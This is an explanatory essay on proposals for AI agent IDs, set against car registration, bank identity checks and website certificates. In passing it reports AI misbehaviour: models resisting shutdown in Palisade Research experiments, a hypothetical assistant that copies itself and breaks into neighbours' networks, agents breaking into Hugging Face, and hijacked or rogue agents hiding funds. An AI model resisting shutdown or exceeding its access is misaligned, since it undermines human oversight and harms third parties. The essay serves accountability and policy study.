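# Where the car registration and bank identity-check analogies for AI agent IDs break down

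## What car registration and bank identity checks do, and how agent IDs borrow from them

An AI agent is an AI system that can take a fairly general instruction, make a plan and carry it out using tools that affect the outside world, for instance by sending an email, executing a contract or running computer code. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives a similar definition. Agents differ from other AI systems in how little the human does along the way. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its deployer is the organisation that runs the AI system for its users. If someone sends ChatGPT to buy a train ticket, that person is the principal and OpenAI is the deployer.

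An agent ID is an identifier attached to an AI agent, plus the information that the identifier contains or links to. Researchers in law and computer science have proposed several versions since 2024, mostly so that an agent's actions can be traced to a person who is accountable for them. They explain the idea by comparing it to existing registration systems, including car registration and the identity checks that banks run on new customers, known as know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Both systems are more complex than a brief comparison suggests.

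### Car registration

A car in the United States carries two marks. The manufacturer assigns one, the vehicle identification number (VIN). The federal rule for VINs, reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements*, mostly sets physical requirements. The number has 17 characters and must appear indelibly on a part of the car meant to be removed only for repair, or on a plate permanently fixed to such a part. A person with normal eyesight standing beside the left windscreen pillar must be able to read it through the glass in daylight. No two vehicles from the 60 years beginning with the 1980 model year may have the same VIN.

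The other mark is the licence plate, which the state issues and anyone behind the car can read. A thief can unscrew it, which is one reason cars also have a VIN. The state's register links the plate to the VIN, and both to the owner's name and address.

The US Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Kansas v. Glover* shows how these pieces work together. Lee's *Court upholds stop of vehicle based on registered owner's having revoked license* describes how a sheriff's deputy on routine patrol in 2016 ran a Chevrolet pickup's plate through the state database and found that it belonged to Charles Glover Jr., whose driving licence Kansas had revoked. The deputy had seen no traffic offence and had not tried to find out who was driving, but he assumed it was the owner and stopped the truck. Glover was at the wheel. The Court held, with one dissent, that the deputy's assumption was reasonable enough for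 a brief stop. The majority added that other facts could remove the suspicion, which may happen if the registered owner is a man in his sixties and the officer sees a woman in her twenties driving. The register identifies a car's owner but not who is driving it, which the deputy could check because he was able to stop the truck.

Access to the register is restricted. Under the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act, state motor vehicle departments may disclose an owner's personal information only for listed uses. These include police and court work, insurers' investigation of claims, and lawsuits, which covers serving papers and investigating before anyone has filed. A pedestrian hit by a car can therefore note the plate number and have a lawyer get the owner's name, but a neighbour who is just curious can't get it this way.

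### Bank identity checks

A bank has to find out who a new customer is. In the US, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to obtain the customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus the date of birth if the customer is an individual. Americans must give a taxpayer number, but foreigners can give a passport number. The bank must verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can check documents such as a driving licence, or compare the customer's information with a credit agency's records or a public database.

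The bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, but it doesn't have to be certain. It also needs procedures for when it cannot form that belief. These cover when to refuse the account, on what terms the customer may use it while the bank tries to verify their identity, when to close it, and when to report the matter to the authorities. The bank must also compare customers with government lists of known or suspected terrorists and keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

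Checking a company's identity is harder, because articles of incorporation prove only that the company exists. A separate regulation, the Customer Due Diligence Rule, therefore requires banks to identify and verify the people who own a company customer. According to DLA Piper's *FinCEN issues exceptive relief from beneficial ownership identification and verification requirements* (2026), a law firm alert, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) stopped requiring banks in February 2026 to repeat these checks each time a customer opens a new account.

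Identity checks cost banks money and drive away some customers, but banks run them because failing to do so can cost more. The checks are part of the anti-money-laundering programme that a bank must run, and the penalties for a bad programme are large. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America, the third-largest penalty in its history. *FinCEN Hits Bank of America With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over AML Failures* (2026) reports that the bank admitted wilfully failing to maintain an adequate programme, to vet the accounts it held for foreign financial institutions and to report suspicious activity. Failing to check identities at account opening was part of the case, but not the main part. The law also provides for fines and imprisonment, though FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that the executives responsible for lax policies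 rarely face criminal consequences.

### Four jobs

In outline, car registration and bank identity checks both attach an identifier to a thing, link that identifier to a person, require someone to check it, and control who may look it up.

| Job | Car registration | Bank identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Bind a mark to a thing | The maker puts a permanent number on the car, and the state issues a plate | The bank numbers an account in its own books |
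| Link the mark to a person | The state register holds the owner's name and address | The bank collects identifying details and verifies them |
| Make someone check it | Police can run the plate and stop the car | The bank must check its customers and faces penalties if it runs a bad programme |
| Control who may look it up | A federal statute limits disclosure to listed uses | The bank holds the file, and outsiders generally need legal process |

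The effort falls in different places, though. Car registration works mostly because a car is a single heavy object that is in one place at a time and has little use off public roads. Police officers don't check the plates of most cars that pass them, but the system still works because they can stop a car when they want to check it.

Binding an account number to a bank account takes almost no work, because the account exists only as an entry in the bank's records and the number can't be separated from it. The bank can still misidentify the customer. The system is strong because customers can only get an account from a bank, and the bank has both the power to refuse them and a reason to use it. A party in that position is a checkpoint. For agent IDs, a checkpoint is any bank, platform or other business that can refuse to deal with an unidentified agent.

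### What the proponents borrow

Both comparisons appeal largely because registration and identity checks link a car or an account to a person. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, imagined an agent that sells someone faulty goods or makes off with a deposit, and asked, "who are you going to sue?" A lawsuit needs a defendant and an address for serving the papers. The natural defendant is whoever started the agent, but that person may have done so months earlier, and no specific rule required them to leave a name. If tracing an agent is possible but expensive, fewer people will do it, and the law will deter less.

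Agents did not raise this problem at first, because every purchase they made was tied to a person. Hadfield notes in the later article that in mid-2025 an agent such as OpenAI's Operator could not buy groceries until the user typed in a name and card details. The companies that build agents are trying to remove that step.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an invented case in which a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up the wifi. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's network. The logs record a version of an agent that nobody will claim, and some of the other models no longer exist. A court cannot begin to decide whether anyone was malicious or careless until it knows whose agent did what. It will also get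 little help from the people involved, since anyone who might be liable would rather their agents were hard to trace.

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for a link between each action of an AI and some human principal, as distinct from "thick identity", which tells one agent from another. They compare thin identity to banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks twice. The first comparison is that KYC ties financial transactions to identifiable people. The second concerns licensing: if regulators license agents for work in medicine or finance, they need a way to trace an unlicensed agent to the firm that made it. They don't claim in either case that tracing is enough. An ID can identify a defendant, but a claim may still not succeed, since the principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Hadfield had raised another difficulty in 2024, which is that courts mostly hold people responsible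 for what they should have foreseen, and an agent's actions are hard to foresee.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) focus more on what carries the identifier than on the person behind it. They propose identifying each instance, meaning one running occurrence of an AI system, roughly one user's session with its own history. Two people who talk to the same model are using two instances, and a user who asks the model to regenerate a reply creates another. They want a separate identifier for each instance because instances of the same system can behave differently. One may have received strange instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked it, while the others behave normally.

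In this proposal, an ID contains a unique string that refers to the instance and a set of attributes, meaning any information that bears on the instance. For a first version, the proposal tentatively suggests a system card (the developer's documentation of the system), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the instances that this one came from or created.

They model the ID on an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance and incident history of one particular plane. An operator can check that history before anyone boards, whereas a licence plate is usually used to look up the owner after something has gone wrong. Because their ID works like a tail number, it need not name the user. They would attach a user's identity perhaps only in high-stakes settings, and perhaps let only government authorities see it. In one scenario, an agent malfunctions and starts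 to spam discussion forums. The forums block it and report its ID to the deployer, who can shut it down and then tell the user. In another, about scam phone calls, they concede that police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so IDs would only save time.

Accordingly, they recommend only "limited experimentation", mainly where agents move large sums or contact people. A service might slow down agents that show no ID, but it should still let them in. At least at first, their scheme would therefore lack the power of refusal that makes bank checks effective.

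Hadfield wants that power. The 2026 article mainly models agent registration on company registration. It mentions vehicle registration and the VIN in a single sentence, as part of a list of precedents that runs from surnames and land titles to pesticides and securities. A firm that does business in a US state files an address and the name of someone who will accept legal papers, so a person with a claim does not have to find the shareholders. Likewise, under a law that makes users or developers liable for what their agents do, each agent would need a public record that ties it to an accountable person or business.

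Those who transact with an agent would do most of the enforcement. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a recruit may work in the country, as do banks if they fail to check that a business is properly registered. Hadfield would place a similar legal duty on an agent's counterparties, and argues that registration could then act as an "off-switch". If a government found an agent breaking the law, it would revoke the agent's registration, counterparties would have to stop dealing with the agent, and the agent would lose its economic value. The program could still run and deal with anyone who ignored the duty to check, so the effect of revocation would depend on how reliably counterparties check. In relying on counterparties, the proposal is closer to KYC than to a car's registration number.

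Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) draw on the licence plate in describing a design from a 25-person workshop in August 2026. An agent would register with a third-party registry, which ties it to a principal, and would receive an identifier that reveals nothing about the principal to the businesses it deals with. Like a plate, the identifier would mean little on its own, but someone with cause to trace the agent could send a request to the registry. A neutral third party could hold sensitive data and release it only through legal process. The link to a principal and the restricted look-up both follow car registration fairly closely.

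Verification is optional in this design. A business may ignore an agent's identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for more. Hadfield and colleagues think agents should have to show ID for weightier acts such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips, but they present the design as something industry could begin without new legislation or a new public body. This makes the design easier to start, but it leaves out the legal duty that the off-switch depends on. Hadfield also warns in her own article that private schemes can govern only their members and the parties to a transaction, so dealing with third parties requires public registration.

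It is still debatable how much agent IDs are needed. Hadfield and colleagues write that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse, which is true almost by definition. Their example is the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but investigators traced those agents to OpenAI. They worry about future cases in which a malicious operator hides its involvement or an agent has no principal at all.

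The licence plate comparison depends on binding, meaning that the mark stays on one thing and that thing is present when someone reads it. The comparison weakens if software can shed or share its mark. The KYC comparison depends on a checkpoint with a duty to check, and it fails wherever an agent can get what it needs from someone who has no such duty. An agent ID could therefore fail as a licence plate and still work as a bank check, or the reverse.

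## Copied agents and forged identifiers, compared with website certificates

A car is easy to count because it is one object, and making a second costs about as much as making the first. A state can therefore give each car a number and expect it to identify that car until it is scrapped. An AI agent has no physical body to number. Its operator can start another copy in seconds, and the copies can divide up work, combine their results and stop running. Agents can't be counted by their hardware either, because even a single conversation with a language model may move between chips in several data centres, as Arbel and colleagues point out.

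Their home-network story shows how easily a count of agents can go wrong. The assistant with the 17 copies is a future version of Anthropic's Claude. Some of the copies consult a service built on an OpenAI model, a group of small open-source Qwen models probes the router, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them. The Claudes could be one agent, because they began as identical copies, or 18, because each has its own task and memory. The Qwen models could be separate agents or just extensions of the others.

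A developer may also replace an agent's model, then its instructions, then its memory, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent. Cars get new engines and doors too, but the VIN stays on one part, so the register still counts it as the same car.

If each of the 17 copies starts 17 more, there are 1 + 17 + 289 = 307 instances, and another round would bring the total to 5,220. A register of instances needs 307 entries for a job that takes about twenty minutes in the story, while a register of principals needs one. The count of 307 also depends on the convention for what counts as an instance, and it would be higher if Chan and colleagues counted every regenerated reply.

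Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system to track the genealogy of agents that fork, clone or merge, and to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years, but they don't specify how it would do this.

### Recording the parent, the principal or a company

One method is to record each instance's parent. The ID that Chan and colleagues propose would do this with links. The 307 instances would then form a family tree with 306 links. In the scam-call scenario, police follow such links from the agents making the calls back to the original agent and its user.

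Deployers can record the links between instances when copying happens through their own software, such as when a user reloads an old session. Chan and colleagues admit that users can avoid this by pasting the history of one instance into a new one, which then looks unrelated. A user can also write a program that combines the outputs of two instances, and the deployer will not detect the combined agent. To catch the pasting, a deployer could check for similarities between the inputs to a user's instances, but Chan and colleagues suggest that such invasive measures may be suitable only in high-stakes settings.

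Losing the link between the original agent and one of its 17 children disconnects 18 instances from the tree. An investigator is then unable to find the principal only if the tree is the sole route to them. If each entry also leads directly to the principal, the investigator needs the tree only to work out what happened and which other instances may have inherited the fault. Parent links are therefore useful when users cooperate, but they are a poor way to find someone who is hiding.

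Thin identity doesn't need the tree. All 307 credentials lead to one principal, and nobody has to decide how many agents there are. A car register likewise records the owner, not the driver.

The drawback is that if an attacker hijacked one of the 307 agents, revoking the principal's registration to stop it would also stop the 306 that work properly. Revoking only the hijacked instance's ID would avoid this, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest principal, who can start a 308th instance for almost nothing, whereas a haulier who loses a lorry has to buy another. A workable register would probably need to cover both instances and principals, so that a government could revoke an instance's ID first and the principal's registration if the trouble continued.

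Arbel and colleagues object to thin identity for a different reason. They think that holding only principals liable will leave much harm undeterred, because principals cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. They compare this to a legal system in which Wal-Mart could be liable for an employee's murderous rampage but the employee could not. They argue that the law should also be able to penalise agents directly, which requires thick identity, with boundaries that match the agents' goals.

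Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is blamed whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will not deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them succeeds, punishing one while the other prospers will not deter them. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. With copies of an AI, it is hard to tell which case applies. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. They cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy.

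Their solution is the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and the law would require its human owners to be identifiable. An AI manager would hold the company's master cryptographic key and use it to issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other AIs. In the wifi example, one Claude might get a token to inspect network settings but not change them, and another a token to spend up to $100. A shop or bank would check that the token is genuine and covers the transaction, but would not need to know whether two tokens belong to the same agent.

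The A-corp replaces the problem of counting with a legal rule. Any action that carries the company's certificate is the company's action, and the company can't plead that a subordinate AI exceeded its authority. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from self-interest. A manager would share broad permissions only with AIs whose goals match its own, because carelessness could lose the company's money and computing power, and companies that got this wrong would go broke.

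That is a prediction about how AIs will behave in an economy that doesn't exist yet. The claim about thin identity is easier to assess, but it is incomplete. The agents in the story got onto the neighbours' networks by entering default passwords, which works without a company certificate. The A-corp's records would show which token someone used to hire an outside mapping service, and that may be enough of a lead, but the intrusion would be unsigned. Under the proposal's own rule, an act without an A-corp's certificate is not legally the A-corp's act.

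Arbel and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say voluntary adoption will not be enough, because accident victims don't choose whom they deal with and some businesses prefer not to ask questions. They would eventually require agents to present credentials and businesses to verify them.

Limited liability is another weakness. The owners would normally risk only what they had put into the company, although courts could reach their other assets if they had underfunded it or used it to hide fraud. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people might use legal personhood to shift liability onto an agent, and doubt that accountability requires legal personhood. Still, Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei to create companies of this kind, and a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" appeared in Delaware in July 2026.

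### Forged and borrowed identifiers

All of these schemes fail if an agent can present a false ID. Chan and colleagues distinguish three threats. In tampering, an attacker alters an ID on its way from the issuer to the party that relies on it. In ID spoofing, the attacker makes up an ID and claims that a trusted issuer wrote it. In instance spoofing, the attacker takes a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent.

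Digital signatures protect well against tampering and ID spoofing. The signer has two linked keys and keeps one private and publishes the other. The signer's software combines the private key with the message to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. If an attacker changes a single character of the message, the check fails, and without the private key the attacker can't produce a new signature that passes.

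Instance spoofing is harder to stop. A valid signature proves that the signer could use the private key. If 307 instances share a key, a signature doesn't show which of them produced it. Giving each instance its own key helps until someone copies an instance together with its key. A signature also doesn't reveal whether an attacker has hijacked the legitimate agent with malicious instructions, since the agent still signs with the same key. Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographically binding an ID to each of an agent's outputs, which makes it harder to take an ID from one agent and attach it to another. They also warn that people may rely too heavily on IDs and accuse innocent users, who may lack the expertise to show where the system failed. They say an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation.

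Innocent drivers have the same trouble, because criminals clone number plates. *Vehicle Number Plates* (Lightwood, 2025), a British transport minister's written answer to Parliament, reports that people contacted the vehicle licensing agency about fines or letters for vehicles they did not recognise 7,377 times in 2020 and 10,461 times in 2024. The minister cautions that these are not confirmed clonings, because some result from clerical errors such as a mistyped registration. Bodyshop Magazine's *Number plate cloning spikes by nine per cent* (2026) gives a figure of 11,394 for 2025, without that caution.

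Number plates are easy to obtain in Britain. Suppliers must check that a customer is entitled to the registration number, but a parliamentary inquiry counted 34,455 registered suppliers, according to IOTA's *MPs warn one in 15 vehicles have illegal number plates*. Many work from private homes or small workshops, and nobody runs background checks on them.

Plates remain useful because the police have other ways to catch a clone. An officer who stops a car can compare its VIN with the one in the register. The government still relies partly on such stops, and *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing* (2026) mentions its support for roadside operations. Cameras can also expose a clone, because a plate seen in Leeds and Plymouth within ten minutes must be on two cars. Neither check works for software agents, because a copied agent has the same internal marks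 as the original, and an agent can normally be active in hundreds of places at once.

Hardware can make an agent's identity harder to copy or mass-produce. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual proposal submitted to the body that sets internet standards, would tie an agent's identity to a security chip or physical token at its two strongest levels of assurance. The manufacturer vouches for the device, and the private key is hard to extract from it. The registry accepts each device for only one identity, so a thousand such identities would require about a thousand devices.

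This makes identities scarce but doesn't count instances, because any number of copies could send their messages through one machine. Drake intends the identity for an accountable actor, not for each running program. Drake also concedes that malware on the machine may be able to use the chip's key and act as the legitimate agent. An officer can look at the car a VIN is attached to, whereas a business that receives a signed message over the internet sees only the signature.

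### What website certificates authenticate

Websites are also software that can be copied, and browsers authenticate them billions of times a day. Arbel and colleagues therefore model their registry on the system browsers use, known as TLS after the protocol that secures the connection. A TLS certificate is a signed digital statement that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given domain name. A company called a certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the domain, usually by asking them to place a particular code on the website or in the domain's settings. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the authority's signature against a list of authorities that its maker trusts, and the site proves that it holds the matching private key.

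A large website may run on thousands of servers that can all use the same certificate. The visitor doesn't know which server answered and rarely needs to. TLS works despite this copying because it authenticates the name without distinguishing between copies, much as thin identity would. A basic certificate is even thinner in one respect, because it identifies a domain but not the person behind it.

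Websites adopted certificates without any government requiring them to. Chan and colleagues attribute the spread of encrypted connections to awareness of the security benefits and to pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations. Browsers warn users about sites without a valid certificate, and since 2018 Google's Chrome has labelled every unencrypted site "not secure". A shop without a certificate would lose customers. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that opened to the public in 2015, also made adoption easier by issuing free certificates and largely automating the application, domain check and renewal. Chan and colleagues propose a similar service for people who run their own agents.

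Agent IDs so far have no equivalent of the browser. A handful of companies make nearly all browsers, and their software automatically checks every site's certificate. Agents deal with shops, banks, forums and one another through many different programs, so no small group of companies could warn everyone. Large platforms or payment firms might eventually take on that role.

The system has also failed badly. In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in but did not disclose it. The fraud was discovered in late August, when a user in Iran got a warning from Chrome. Google had programmed the browser to accept only certain authorities for Google's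 own sites. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The Dutch government had to replace its own DigiNotar certificates, although they had nothing to do with the Iranian attack.

Google had never been a customer of DigiNotar. Any authority on the browsers' lists could vouch for any website, so every site was only as safe as the weakest authority. Competing agent registries would have the same problem. Drake acknowledges that a dishonest registrar could pass off ordinary software keys as chip-backed ones, and that the central index could not detect this by itself.

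After the DigiNotar breach, Google engineers designed public logs of certificates, and Chrome has required new certificates to appear in them since 2018. A domain's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs make a false certificate hard to keep secret, though they don't prevent one from being issued. A log of agent IDs could likewise let people find agents registered in their name, if it recorded the principal in a form they could recognise.

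Even a properly issued certificate doesn't guarantee that a website is honest. A fraudster who registers a domain that resembles a bank's controls that domain, and so can get a valid certificate for it. By the end of 2019, most phishing sites used encrypted connections. An agent ID could mislead people in the same way if they took proof of registration as proof of good conduct.

Conduct can be certified in principle, but the web precedent is discouraging. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* how TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy practices, often did not carry out the checks it advertised. They cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that TRUSTe-certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Untrustworthy sites presumably had more to gain from the seal.

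### Revocation and the off-switch

Hadfield's off-switch depends on revoking an agent's registration. Certificate authorities can also revoke certificates, and in some circumstances must do so within 24 hours, but revocation works poorly. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), from the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, lists several faults. Authorities don't always revoke certificates on time, even when they know exactly which ones to revoke. Browsers have to ask a third party about a certificate's status, which slows pages down, and the answer may arrive late or never. Browsers have generally allowed the connection when they couldn't confirm a certificate's status, because refusing would block many honest sites.

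The Forum decided to rely more on expiry dates, which a browser can check against the clock without contacting anyone. The maximum certificate lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026 and, according to DigiCert, a certificate authority, will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. All four browser makers that voted supported the change, as did 25 of the 30 authorities; the other five abstained. The maximum time for which authorities may reuse evidence that an applicant controls a domain will also drop, from 398 days to 10, so nearly every certificate will require fresh proof, as Richard Hicks notes in a guide to the change.

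If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life and nobody revokes the certificate, it stays usable for another 199 days on average under the old maximum and 23.5 days under the new one. But the new maximum requires a site to renew its certificate about eight times a year, which is tolerable only because software like Let's Encrypt's renews it automatically.

An agent register could do the same by issuing credentials that expire quickly and not renewing them for any agent that a government wanted to shut out. Counterparties would only need to check a signature and an expiry date. The credentials would have to expire far sooner than a website's, though. An agent that makes one purchase a second can make 3,600 in an hour, so even a one-hour credential leaves room for a good deal of harm. But if the register went offline for longer than a credential's lifetime, every honest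 agent would be shut out too.

Arbel and colleagues instead propose querying the registry at each transaction, and expect each check to take roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. Browsers' experience suggests this would work poorly for routine web traffic, where one page may trigger dozens of queries. That experience is less relevant to payments, because card networks already seek approval for most purchases while the customer waits, and a shop can decline the sale if no answer comes. The off-switch is therefore most plausible when an agent spends money, and much less plausible when it only reads pages or posts messages.

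Some designers don't want the registry to be able to revoke an agent's identity. Drake's draft forbids anyone from doing so, and the registry keeps its record permanently. The governing body could withdraw a registrar's accreditation, but this would affect every agent that the registrar sponsors, and each could move to another registrar. Drake argues that a registry should record who an agent is and leave others to decide what it may do. Cars are treated similarly, since a state can suspend a car's registration without changing its VIN. To be able to stop an agent from trading, a government that adopted Drake's registry would have to issue a separate licence that could be revoked, and require businesses to check that as well.

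## Open-weight models, national borders and the lack of a checkpoint

Know-your-customer rules work through firms that customers need and that regulators can punish. Almost everyone needs a bank, and all banks must check identity, so a customer who refuses to show identification at one will be asked for it at the next.

Running an AI agent doesn't require any such firm. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public. Suppose a fraudster in Ohio does this on a home computer, adds free agent software, and tells the agent to sell tickets to concerts that don't exist. There is no deployer, so nobody issues the agent an ID. The internet provider carries the agent's traffic without checking what produced it. The first party that could demand an ID is a business whose service the agent needs, such as a marketplace to list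 the tickets, a phone network to call buyers, or a bank to receive the money.

Chan and colleagues admit that they had not worked out how IDs would apply to agents that users run themselves. They suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt but leave the details to future work. In discussing these agents, they worry about honest users, who could lose access to services that require an ID or have to go through a deployer. They consider dishonest users in their scam-call scenario, where a scammer could choose a deployer that doesn't issue IDs or use no deployer. They suggest that the phone company could require an ID before it connects an agent.

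Hardware limits what people can run at home. At four bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold, while one with 30 billion takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good card. Someone who wants hundreds of copies of a powerful model will probably have to rent chips. Cloud providers could therefore be a checkpoint for large operations, but they would be little help against the ticket seller, who needs only one small agent.

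### Liability when nobody can find the operator

Shruti Rajagopalan sorts agents into three categories in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. In the first, one firm builds and deploys the agent. In the second, the developer and deployer are separate but known. In the third, nobody can identify either. Rajagopalan tests each category against five legal doctrines and finds that all five fail in the third, because there is nobody to hold responsible. Agency law requires a principal, products liability a maker or seller, enterprise liability a business, and negligence someone who was careless. Strict liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it still requires someone to pay.

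The ticket seller's agent could belong to either of the last two categories. Its model has a developer, and its deployer is the fraudster. But a cheated buyer has only some messages and a payment request, and can't tell from them which model wrote them or who was running it. The case is in the third category until someone finds the fraudster, and then it moves to the second. An agent ID could speed up that move, but people who want to stay in the third category have good reason not to get one.

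Most political attention has gone to the first category. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley proposed at a September 2026 hearing to make technology firms liable for attacks by their AI agents. That would help when the firm is known. Making the developer of an open-weight model liable would be harder to justify, because the developer can't monitor or switch off copies that other people run. *AI Identity* (2026), an April survey, found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents.

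Rajagopalan proposes a system of registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension, drawn from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. Financial responsibility, which for a haulier usually means insurance, deals with the possibility that a defendant traced through an ID has no money. But the system still starts with registration, which the ticket seller will skip unless someone turns unregistered agents away.

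### Making counterparties check

The strongest reply is Hadfield's proposal to make whoever deals with an agent responsible for checking its registration. The agent's origin then matters much less, because a bank can refuse an unregistered agent whether the agent runs in an OpenAI data centre or on a home computer in Ohio. Hadfield similarly argues that if commercial buyers must check that AI models are registered, foreign developers will have to register to reach the market.

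*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Kevin Werbach's proposal to give registered agents legal protections so that deployers want to register. This might attract honest people who run their own agents.

Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of an open-weight model it downloads for internal use. She writes that such models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell outside her definition of a frontier model. That is out of date, since the best open-weight models are now only months behind the leading closed ones.

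A more basic problem with counterparty checks is that the counterparty may not know it is dealing with an agent. Some agents work inside their user's own browser, already logged in as the user. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, explains that the service may then receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals as it would from the person. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may sometimes detect automation, but not reliably. A duty to check every agent's ID would therefore require services to establish whether each customer is human. Chan and colleagues suggest that visitors who fail a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from software, could be required to show an ID. They expect this to work only temporarily, because software keeps getting better at passing such tests.

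This matters less at a bank, which has already verified the account holder. If an agent sends money through its principal's online banking, the bank may not know that software made the payment, but it knows whose account it was. The bank therefore has thin identity without any agent ID, while a forum that lets people register with a throwaway email address does not.

People can also lend an ID, or use a registered agent to buy something for an unregistered one. Chan and colleagues compare this to adults who buy alcohol for minors, and think it would be difficult to prevent. But the lender takes a risk, because complaints about the borrower's agent would lead back to the lender.

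Hadfield and colleagues warn that if agents can't use ordinary payment systems, they may turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no identity layer and no way to reverse a transaction. A rogue agent could earn money in the informal economy and keep it in hidden wallets. It would still need sellers who accept the currency, and anyone who wanted dollars would usually have to go through an exchange, and many exchanges are subject to KYC rules. Cryptocurrency is therefore less useful than a bank account, but it is probably enough for an agent that mainly wants to buy computing power or hire people online.

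Hadfield and colleagues argue against starting by extending KYC requirements across the economy, because that would be "onerous and hard to implement effectively or uniformly". They would rather AI companies train their agents to avoid cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. This training could restrain an agent acting on its own initiative, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster, who can give the instruction. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to remove the restriction.

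### How much crime do bank checks stop?

Evidence from banking suggests that even a well-funded system of checks fails to stop most criminal money. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that European authorities had confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Ronald Pol, in a 2020 article in *Policy Design and Practice*, estimated the effect of anti-money-laundering policy on criminal finances at less than 0.1%, and found that compliance costs were more than a hundred times the sums recovered.

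Neither figure separates the effect of identity checks from that of the rest of the anti-money-laundering system. Both measure money that the authorities recovered, so they miss any fraud that people never attempted because the bank asked for a passport. They are better evidence that criminals keep their money than that KYC deters nobody.

A field experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, published in 2012, is closer to what Hadfield proposes. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly, the researchers emailed more than 3,700 firms that form companies, in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. These firms are smaller and more numerous than banks, and regulators watch many of them less closely. The shops, forums and freelancers that deal with AI agents would be even more numerous.

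An agent ID can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent most crime. If its purpose is to give an injured person someone to sue, the records only have to exist when a court asks for them. The banking evidence counts mainly against using IDs to shut agents down, because a revoked agent needs only a few careless counterparties to keep operating.

### Limiting the action

Loosemore proposes a method that partly avoids the need to know who or what is acting. If an agent presents evidence of who runs it and what its user has allowed, the service should check the evidence and keep a record. Even if the agent presents none, the service should apply safeguards to any action with serious consequences, including a spending cap, a fresh request for the person's confirmation, a receipt, and a way to undo the action. A valid login would count as evidence that someone controls the account, but not that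 a human performed the action.

Suppose an agent's instructions have been hijacked and it tries to move $5,000 out of its user's savings. A $200 transfer cap would stop it whether or not the agent had declared itself. Asking the user to confirm would also stop it, as long as the request goes through a channel the agent can't use. An agent with access to the user's phone and email might be able to approve the transfer itself.

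The limits mostly protect users from their own agents. A dishonest user will confirm every step, so only caps and reversible payments help the ticket seller's victims. The limits also do little about harm that comes from volume. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. People, not autonomous agents, were behind those objections, and each may have been reasonable. Loosemore says that Know Your Agent won't deal with all such pressure, and doesn't yet know whether methods from payments will suit benefits, health or housing.

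### The AI AGENT Act

A bill before the US Senate would turn some large platforms into checkpoints, although its main purpose is to require them to let agents in. Senator Mark Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it went to the Senate Commerce Committee as S. 5051. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

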